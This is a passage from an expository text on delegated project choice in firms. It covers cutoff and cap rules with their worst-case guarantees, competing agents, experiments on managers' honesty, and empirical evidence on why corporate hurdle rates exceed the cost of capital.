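These percentages describe the least favourable case, and most cases are much better. With ten uniform projects and unrelated tastes, the cutoff from the last proof is 0.9 and yields 68% of the first best, while the best cutoff, about 0.725, yields 91%. A head office that knows the distribution should therefore calculate the best cutoff instead of using the one from the proof. It also needs to know how many projects the manager has, because a cutoff of 0.725 yields 61% of the first best when there are only two.

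Without knowing the distribution, head office can't guarantee itself any share at all when it deals with one manager. Every project might fall just short of its cutoff, and if it has no cutoff, the manager might propose something nearly worthless. (The earlier bounds on worst-case regret needed no distribution because they limit the size of the loss, not its share of the first best.)

The share of the first best also depends on which payoff counts as zero. If the company in the warehouse example earns 100 from its existing business whatever it builds, it gets 101 out of a possible 101.99. That is 99% of the first best, but the company still loses 0.99.

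The guarantees also don't cover total welfare. In the same example, the company gets 1 on average whether head office permits the warehouse or refuses it. The manager also gets 1 if the warehouse is permitted, but gets almost nothing if it is refused, in which case the company builds nothing 99% of the time. Permitting the warehouse therefore creates about twice as much total value as refusing it.

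### When the agent has to search

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also extend the guarantee to an agent who must pay to investigate. In this version, both sides know what each project would be worth, but not whether it is feasible. Project $i$ is feasible with probability $q_i$, and finding out costs the agent $k_i$. The principal also counts this cost as its own loss.

Head office should then apply its cutoff to

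$$v_i - \frac{k_i}{q_i},$$

the project's value minus the average search cost per feasible project of its kind. For example, a line worth 0.9 that is feasible half the time and costs 0.1 to investigate scores 0.7. A warehouse worth 0.8 that is feasible 90% of the time and costs 0.045 to investigate scores 0.75, so a cutoff between the two would permit only the warehouse. With a suitable cutoff, head office gets at least half of what it would get by conducting the best possible search itself. This assumes that each investigation is worth its cost to the manager. If the manager can investigate only a limited number of projects, the guarantee falls to about 32%.

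The agent in this model can investigate projects in any order. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) finds a much weaker guarantee when projects arrive one after another and the agent must propose each at once or lose it. In some examples with $n$ rounds, no rule secures more than a share of order $1/n$ of what the principal could get by doing the search itself, because the agent may pass up a good project in the hope of one it likes far better. The principal can always secure a share of $1/n$ by accepting proposals only in the most promising round.

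### When the principal can't check the value

All these cutoffs require head office to verify what the manager proposes. If each check costs money, no fixed share of the first best can be guaranteed, as Hajiaghayi and colleagues showed. If head office can't check at all, it can only permit or forbid projects by name. Even the best menu may then secure only a tiny share of the first best, as in the earlier example from Khodabakhsh and colleagues.

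Khodabakhsh and colleagues therefore compare a simple rule, a cap, with the best menu. They again assume that $u_i = v_i + b_i$ with a known bias $b_i$, and that the values are independent and never negative. A cap permits every project whose bias is at most some limit. In their equipment example, where the bias is the price, the cap is a spending limit. They prove that the best cap yields at least a third as much as the best menu.

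For the proof, let $B$ be the largest bias on the best menu. The manager could always take the project with that bias, so the manager's payoff $v_i + b_i$ from the chosen project $i$ is at least $B$. The company's payoff $v_i$ is therefore the sum of two nonnegative parts, $B - b_i$ and $v_i + b_i - B$. Let $D$ and $S$ be their respective averages.

- A cap at $B$ permits everything on the best menu, so the manager does at least as well as before. Since no permitted project has a bias above $B$, the company gets at least $S$.
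- A cap at $B - D/2$ yields at least $D/2$. The projects it excludes contribute at most half of $D$, so those it keeps contribute the other half. Other permitted projects might tempt the manager away, but only by offering a payoff of at least $B$. With a bias of at most $B - D/2$, such a project must be worth at least $D/2$ to the company. (The full proof uses independence to deal with tempting projects whose values are uncertain.)

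The best menu yields $S + D$. This is at most the payoff from the first cap plus twice the payoff from the second, so it is at most three times the payoff from the better cap.

A third is the best possible guarantee for caps. In one example, the best menu yields about 0.030 and no cap yields more than about 0.010, because any cap loose enough to admit more than one project also admits one that the manager will choose over a project that is better for head office. But finding the best menu is NP-hard, while finding the best cap takes at most one comparison per project. The guarantee fails if the manager also has an outside option of uncertain value that head office can't forbid. Caps can then do very badly, though only when the best menu depends on huge values that occur extremely rarely.

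### Competing agents

A principal can often ask several agents for proposals. Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin (2023), in *Delegating to Multiple Agents*, consider a grant agency that invites one proposal from each of several research teams and funds the one it values most. Only the winning team benefits. If the teams know each other's projects, the agency gets at least the value of the second-best team's best project, even without knowing the distribution of project values, because the strongest team would lose if it proposed anything worse. With two teams that each have two projects, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the agency gets at least 0.533 on average, against a first best of 0.8. With five such teams, it gets at least 0.808, against 0.909.

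The agency's payoff can depend on how it breaks ties. Suppose each of two teams has a good project, worth 1 to the agency and 0.1 to the team, and a poor one, worth 0.2 to the agency and 1 to the team. If the agency tosses a coin between equal proposals, the teams may both propose their poor projects, since a 50% chance of 1 is better than a certain 0.1. If ties always go to team A, team B can't win with its poor project when A also proposes a poor one. B would switch to its good project and A would have to match it, so the agency would get 1.

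Uncertainty about rivals can have the same effect as the coin. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that if the teams can't see each other's projects and want the opposite of what the agency wants, each may gamble on a proposal it strongly prefers but that rarely wins. Even with equally capable teams, an agency that doesn't know the distribution can then get almost nothing when a payoff close to 1 was possible.

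An agency that does know the distribution can protect itself with a cutoff. Bechtel and Dughmi (2024), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Delegated Search*, study $k$ agents whose projects come from the same distributions. Set the cutoff $c$ so that a given agent has no project above it with probability $p$. Some project passes with probability $1 - p^k$, and the principal then gets at least $c$. The agent with the best project has no other passing project with probability at least $p$, and in that case it can't substitute a worse one. The principal's payoff is therefore at least

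$$(1 - p^k)\,c + p\,(M - c).$$

If $p^k + p = 1$, this equals $pM$, so the principal secures a share $p$ of the first best.

| Agents | Guaranteed share of the first best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 84% |
| 100 | 97% |

The guarantee holds even if each agent proposes whatever is worst for the principal among the projects that could still win. Bechtel and Dughmi conclude that the gain comes mostly from a larger pool of acceptable projects, not from competition. But a larger pool isn't enough, because a single agent with 100 identically distributed projects could still limit the principal to half of the full-information payoff. If 100 agents each had one of those projects, the principal would see them all and could pick the best. Spreading the projects across agents helps because the agent with the best one then has little else to propose.

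This also explains why adding weak agents doesn't help. If one team has all the valuable projects, the agency in effect deals with that team alone, and it is again guaranteed only half of the full-information payoff. A grant agency therefore gains more from a shortlist of comparable teams than from a long list with only one strong team.

### Choosing several projects together

Head office may be able to fund more than one project, subject to some limit. For the gambler, Kleinberg and Weinberg prove that the guarantee of half still holds if the limit is a matroid. A limit is a matroid if any part of a permitted set is also permitted and if, given two permitted sets of different sizes, head office can always add to the smaller set some project that only the larger one contains. "At most three projects" is a matroid, and so is "at most one project per region". A budget of \$10 million usually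 isn't. If one project costs \$10 million and two others cost \$5 million each, head office can fund the expensive project or both cheaper ones, but it can't add a cheaper one to the expensive one.

*Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) uses stronger versions of the prophet inequality to derive guarantees for delegation under several kinds of limit, including budgets. According to Hajiaghayi and Shin, Banihashem and colleagues showed in 2025 that the exact correspondence between delegation and the gambler's problem holds only for matroids. If the limit requires only that every subset of a permitted set is also permitted, the principal can still secure a constant share of the first best, but the gambler can't.

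An example shows why delegation can be easier. Suppose a company can build in only one of 200 regions. Each region has three sites, and each site is worth 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. At least one region almost certainly has three good sites, so the first best is very close to 3. Head office can get nearly all of it by accepting only plans with three good sites, since the manager has seen every site and can find a region that qualifies.

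A gambler who sees the sites one by one, region by region, has to commit to a region after seeing its first good site. The region's other two sites add only 2/3 on average, so the gambler gets at most 1.67 on average. If each region had ten sites, each good with probability 1/10, and there were enough regions, the first best would be close to 10, but the gambler would get less than 2 on average.

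The exact size of the constant share is a subject of current research, including *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (2026).

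## Evidence from experiments and companies

Two testable predictions of the theory are that agents misreport when they benefit from it, and that principals respond by rejecting some projects they would have gained from. Laboratory experiments are better suited to testing the first, because the experimenter knows what every project is worth. Evidence on the second comes mostly from companies' hurdle rates.

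### An experiment on project selection

*Project selection with biased advice* (Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman, 2025) studied agents who compete for one budget. Each group had a principal and two or three agents. Each agent privately saw whether its own project was good or poor and then reported "High" or "Low". If the principal funded a project, the principal and the winning agent each received its value and the other agents got nothing. If the principal funded none, every agent drew a new project and the group tried again.

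An agent with a poor project has a reason to admit it, because funding it would use up the budget before a good one arrives. Let $q$ be the chance that a project is poor, and let poor and good projects be worth $v_L$ and $v_H$. Suppose there are two agents and the other one is honest. Admitting to a poor project pays only if the other project is poor too. The group then starts afresh, and each agent is equally likely to end up with a good project, so honesty is worth $q v_H/2$. A liar wins for certain if the other project is poor and half the time if it is good, so lying is worth $v_L(1+q)/2$. Honesty therefore pays when

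$$v_L \le \frac{q}{1+q}\,v_H.$$

In the first experiment, 277 subjects each played once, and a good project was always worth \$10. The shares in the last column follow from the regression estimates.

| Treatment | Highest $v_L$ at which honesty pays | Actual $v_L$ | Poor projects reported honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 90% of projects poor | \$4.74 | \$2.00 | 85% |
| 75% poor | \$4.29 | \$2.00 | 51% |
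| 60% poor | \$3.75 | \$2.00 | 65% |
| 90% poor, poor projects worth more | \$4.74 | \$3.50 | 74% |
| 90% poor, poor projects worth still more | \$4.74 | \$5.00 | 51% |
| 90% poor, three agents | \$2.99 | \$2.00 | 72% |

Agents lied more when a poor project was worth more to them and when they had more rivals, as the theory predicts. But the theory also predicts a sharp switch from honesty to lying, which did not occur. When poor projects were worth \$5, the theory predicts that every agent would lie, yet half the reports were honest. Honesty was no more common when 75% of projects were poor, although it should have been more profitable than lying there. That treatment had only 15 groups, and its result doesn't differ significantly from the result with 60% poor projects.

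In a second experiment, 219 subjects played ten times with changing partners. Cutting the share of poor projects from 90% to 60% reduced honesty by 33 percentage points, compared with 20 in the first experiment. Adding a third agent reduced it by 21 points, compared with 13. Honesty declined slowly over the ten games. Agents consistently underestimated one another's honesty. The pessimists among them responded most strongly to the incentives, while the optimists stayed fairly honest in every treatment.

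When agents were more honest, the chosen projects were not always better. When 90% of projects are poor and agents admit to 85% of them, about 13.5% of all projects are poor ones that the agent calls good, while only 10% are good. A "High" report is then true only 43% of the time, assuming agents never understate a good project. When 60% of projects are poor and agents admit to just 65% of them, a "High" report is true 66% of the time. A company can't judge how reliable its managers' proposals are from their honesty alone, because reliability also depends on how rare good projects are. Only reducing the number of rivals improved both honesty and the quality of the chosen projects.

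According to the model, the principals should have accepted the first "High" report in every game, but only 52% did so in the first experiment and 58% in the second. Another 20% to 25% rejected everything at first. Between 11% and 14% waited until one agent had admitted to a poor project, then accepted that agent's next "High" report. This was sensible, since some agents lied and waiting cost nothing. The theory recommends committing to a rule, but these principals never announced one and refused projects only because they doubted the reports.

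Agents could not build a reputation because their partners changed. Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues cite an experiment by Tergiman and Villeval in which senders faced the same partner repeatedly. The senders told fewer lies that the partner could detect and relied more on lies they could deny. So the quotas and future rewards that theory recommends for recurring choices may work less well against claims that nobody can check later.

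### Honesty in budget reports

Accounting researchers have studied a simpler lie, overstating a cost to get a larger budget. In a typical experiment, the manager privately knows what a job will cost and asks head office for a budget. If the budget exceeds the cost, the manager benefits from the difference, known as slack. A manager who cares only about money should claim as much as possible. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting* (Evans, Hannan and colleagues, 2001) and the experiments that followed it, many subjects gave up some or all of this gain.

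Agents' honesty depends on their pay, their colleagues and their superior's information. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy–When There Is Money in It*, subjects reported less truthfully when their pay depended more on what they reported. Honest colleagues made them more truthful, but this effect was weaker under strong incentives. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012) found that managers pad their budgets more when other employees share the benefit, which makes the lie easier to justify. A purely selfish manager would not care about the colleagues' share. Abdel-Rahim and Stevens (2021), in *Can the Superior's Choice of an Information System Diminish its Behavioral Benefit?*, confirmed that managers are more honest when a randomly assigned information system lets the superior learn more about how honest the budget is.

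*Honesty Is the Best Policy* found that the effectiveness of audits had no significant influence. This fits poorly with the theory of audits, in which people are honest only because they might get caught. But a small sample or a mild penalty can also produce an insignificant result, so this finding doesn't show that audits are useless.

### What partial honesty means for the contract

If some managers are honest but head office can't tell which, it should allow for honesty without trusting everybody. In the earlier example, a new project was worth 1 to head office and cost the manager between 0 and 1, and the alternative was a standard project worth 0.4. Head office did best by offering every manager a price of 0.3, for an average gain of 0.09.

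Now suppose a share $h$ of managers always report their true cost. Head office can ask for the cost and reimburse it up to a cap $p$. Honest managers receive exactly their cost, while the others claim $p$. The average gain is

$$h\left(0.6p - \frac{p^2}{2}\right) + (1-h)\,p\,(0.6-p),$$

which is largest at $p = 0.6/(2-h)$, where it equals $0.18/(2-h)$.

| Share of honest managers | Best cap | Gain with best cap | Gain from a fixed price of 0.3 | Gain from a cap of 0.6 |
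|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.34 | 0.103 | 0.090 | 0.045 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 75% | 0.48 | 0.144 | 0.090 | 0.135 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.180 |

A cap of 0.6 amounts to trusting every report, since it approves every project that would be worth doing at its reported cost. When half the managers are honest, this cap brings head office no more than a contract designed for liars, and a cap of 0.4 brings a third more than either. Head office loses little if the cap is slightly off. If it expects 75% of managers to be honest and only 50% are, its cap of 0.48 yields 0.115 rather than 0.120.

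A dislike of lying also makes some fragile contracts workable. In the running example, head office paid the manager 0.4 for the production line to make up for the warehouse, and a misjudgement of 0.01 was enough to make the scheme fail. If the manager would give up 0.1 to avoid lying, any payment between 0.3 and 0.5 keeps the reports truthful. Head office can then pay 0.3, a quarter less.

These calculations treat honesty as fixed, but the experiments suggest that it depends on the contract. A bonus that raises the reward for a favourable report may therefore encourage lying in two ways, by increasing the gain from a lie and by making managers less reluctant to tell one. Honesty also declined with experience in the project-selection game, so a head office that relies on it should check from time to time that managers are still reporting truthfully.

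### Who proposes and who decides

Most of the models assume that someone lower down proposes projects and someone higher up decides. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* cites two surveys from the 1980s that support this. Stanley and Block surveyed 121 multinational companies in 1984, and 88% of those that answered reported that projects started at the bottom of the organisation, while 70% reported centralised decisions. Ross's survey of manufacturers, mentioned earlier, covered about 400 optional projects in energy conservation alone. About 100 were complete by 1981, and the rest were under way or planned for the next few years.

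With so many small projects, head office can hardly know every alternative that a plant engineer considered and dropped. But the surveys are old and describe only the procedure. They don't show that managers hide good projects. To detect that, a researcher would need to learn about projects that never reached head office.

Companies announce rules in advance, as the theory recommends. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) cites surveys finding that roughly 90% of large firms make investment decisions using discount rates, which are their minimum required returns, or hurdle rates. These rates rarely change. In a survey by Graham, cited in Gormsen and Huber's 2023 draft, 41% of US firms had not changed their hurdle rate by 1% or more in the previous ten years. Firms therefore seem able to stick to a cutoff, although they may make exceptions while the official rate stays the same.

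### Hurdle rates above the cost of capital

In textbook finance, a company accepts any project that returns more than its cost of capital, the return its lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at the same risk. Poterba and Summers (1995), in *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, asked the chief executives of the Fortune 1,000 for their companies' hurdle rates, the minimum returns they require from a project. The 228 usable replies gave an average of 12.2% after inflation. Shares had returned about 7% a year since the mid-1920s, and corporate bonds less than 2%.

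Standard measures of risk did not explain the differences in hurdle rates between companies. Within a company, the highest and lowest hurdle rates were 11.2 percentage points apart on average. Fewer than a quarter of the executives replied, and Poterba and Summers acknowledge that those worried about short-sighted investment may have been more likely to reply.

Later studies compared the answers with each company's own cost of capital. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) found in *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?* that US firms' discount rates were about twice their cost of capital. Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?* (2017) reports an average discount rate of 15% and an average cost of capital of 8%, based on responses from 127 finance chiefs. Brunzell, Liljeblom and Vaihekoski (2011) also found that discount rates exceeded the cost of capital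 in a sample of 157 Nordic firms, though the gap was only weakly related to short-term pressure on managers.

*Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) uses what executives told investors and analysts on conference calls between 2002 and 2021, rather than surveys, and covers about 2,500 firms in 20 countries. Gormsen and Huber put the average gap at 3 percentage points and report that it rose from 3 to 5 points in the United States between 2002 and 2020. Part of the gap arises because many firms leave head office's costs of administering a project out of its forecast and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Firms that include all such costs have a much smaller gap, but they still have one.

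The rates also affect how much firms invest. When a firm's gap widened by one percentage point, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower, and firms with higher discount rates earned higher returns on their projects. This is fairly strong evidence for the second prediction, that companies turn down projects that would have been worth more than they cost, but it doesn't show why they do so.

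### Five explanations

The agency explanation, developed in the previous sections, is that a higher hurdle rate pushes managers towards projects that are better for the company, or limits what they can keep by padding their costs. On the conference calls, 59% of the firms that explained a gap or an unchanged rate argued that it creates value, and Gormsen and Huber report that many managers see stable rates as a guard against empire building. Ball Corporation's finance chief, for instance, defended a rate of 9% when the company's cost of capital was below 6%. But executives have a reason to sound disciplined in front of investors, and they were mostly describing how to reassure shareholders, which is a different problem from getting division managers to propose better projects.

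Hurdle rates respond slowly to the cost of capital. Changes in the cost had no visible effect within two years, and after three or four years a rise of one point went with a rise of only 0.25 points in the discount rate. Agency theory can explain some of this. Take the earlier model with a Poisson number of projects averaging $\mu$, and let a project's value to the company be $x - k$, where $x$ is its return, uniform between −1 and 1, and $k$ is the cost of capital. The same differential equation as before gives the lowest acceptable return on a project worth $u$ to the manager:

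$$1 - \frac{1-k}{1 + \mu u(1-k)/4}.$$

For the projects the manager likes most ($u = 1$), increasing $k$ from 0 to 0.1 raises this minimum by 0.046 if the manager has two projects on average and by 0.009 if the manager has ten. A higher cost of capital also makes the manager's alternatives less valuable, so head office gains less by holding out for them.

In the agency model, the hurdle rate responds weakly to changes in the cost of capital, however long the company has to adjust. But in Gormsen and Huber's data, the response comes close to one-to-one after more than ten years. The delay therefore looks more like a reluctance to change the rules, perhaps to keep them credible, than like companies setting the hurdle rate that is optimal in the agency model.

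#### Scarce managerial time

A project uses managers' attention as well as money. Jagannathan and colleagues found that firms short of qualified managers or staff add a larger premium, and that cash-rich firms use higher discount rates. They conclude that these firms pass up profitable projects to be ready for better ones. An earlier study, *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting* (Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan, 2011), found that growth firms set higher hurdle rates despite having a lower cost of capital.

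The last finding fits the agency explanation just as well, because Armstrong and Vickers's threshold also rises with the number of projects a manager is likely to have, and growth firms presumably have many. The shortage of managers is better evidence, because the threshold in the agency models does not depend on it. A shortage of money seems to matter less than a shortage of managers' time, although the studies disagree. Jagannathan and colleagues found that financially constrained firms add a smaller premium, whereas Gormsen and Huber found larger gaps at such firms.

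#### The value of waiting

A company that can postpone an irreversible investment may want to wait for more information even if the investment is already worthwhile. Suppose a factory costs 100 and will turn out to be worth 130 or 80, with equal probability. If the company builds now, it gains 5 on average. If it can wait a year to learn the value, it will build only if the factory is worth 130. Its average gain is then 15, which is worth 13.6 today at a 10% cost of capital. The company can approximate waiting by setting a hurdle rate high enough that it rejects the factory for now.

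The data support this explanation too. Gormsen and Huber found that an increase in risk raises discount rates more at firms whose assets are hard to sell or reuse. Risk was also the second most common reason executives gave for a gap, cited by 33% of the firms.

#### Optimistic forecasts

If head office expects managers to exaggerate, it may raise the hurdle rate to correct for it. Poterba and Summers point out that this works badly when projects differ in length. Suppose two projects each cost 100 and break even at a 10% cost of capital, one with equal payments over five years and the other over ten. If managers inflate every payment by 10%, the projects appear to return 13.8% and 12.3%. A hurdle rate of 13% then accepts the short project and rejects the long one, although they are equally good. Dividing the forecast payments by 1.1 would correct both.

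Firms with higher hurdle rates earn higher returns, which wouldn't happen if the rates only corrected for exaggeration. Exaggeration therefore can't explain the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it.

#### Market power

Market power better explains how firms can maintain high hurdle rates than why they want them. A firm with little competition can turn down decent projects without losing customers to rivals. Gormsen and Huber found that a firm one standard deviation above the average in market power at the start of the period widened the gap between its discount rate and its cost of capital by 1.8 percentage points more than an average firm over the next 19 years. Firms with little market power lowered their discount rates as capital became cheaper. The pattern held after excluding communications, health care and utilities, where other changes might have been responsible.

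This suggests that part of the gap is a habit that competition would remove. If a hurdle rate improved managers' proposals, it would also make a competitive firm more profitable, so the firm would have less reason to give it up.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Comparing average hurdle rates across firms can't show which explanation is right, since several predict the same differences. More useful data would come from inside a company and cover the projects it rejected as well as those it approved. For each project, researchers would need to know who had the idea, what return the manager forecast, whether the project could wait, and what it earned if the company went ahead with it.

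| Reason for the high hurdle rate | Does it apply to projects that head office found itself? | Does it apply to now-or-never projects? | Actual return on projects that barely pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers propose their favourites | No | Yes | Above the cost of capital |
| Managerial time is scarce | Yes | Yes | Above the cost of capital |
| Waiting is valuable | Yes | No | Above the cost of capital |
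| Managers' forecasts are too high | No | Yes | About the cost of capital |

Market power isn't in the table because it could accompany any of these reasons. Poterba and Summers offer a hint about the first column. The few executives who explained why their hurdle rates differed suggested that strategic projects, such as entering a new market, face low rates. If such projects tend to come from the top, this pattern favours the agency or forecast-based explanation. But companies may also see benefits in these projects that the forecasts leave out.

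The most telling test would be to raise the hurdle rate in randomly chosen divisions, say from 10% to 15%, and see what their managers propose. If time is scarce or waiting is valuable, the projects returning 10% to 15% will disappear and nothing else has to change. If managers had been hiding better projects, some will now propose one returning 18%, for example, so the number of proposals above 15% should rise. Researchers would have to use realised returns, because managers could also clear the new hurdle by inflating their forecasts.

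Researchers could run the same test in a laboratory at lower cost. They would give each agent several projects and have the principal announce a cutoff. The principal would see only the projects the agent proposes, and the researchers would compare proposals under different cutoffs. The experiment would rule out staff shortages, the option to wait and inflated forecasts, so agency would be the only one of these reasons left for refusing a good project.
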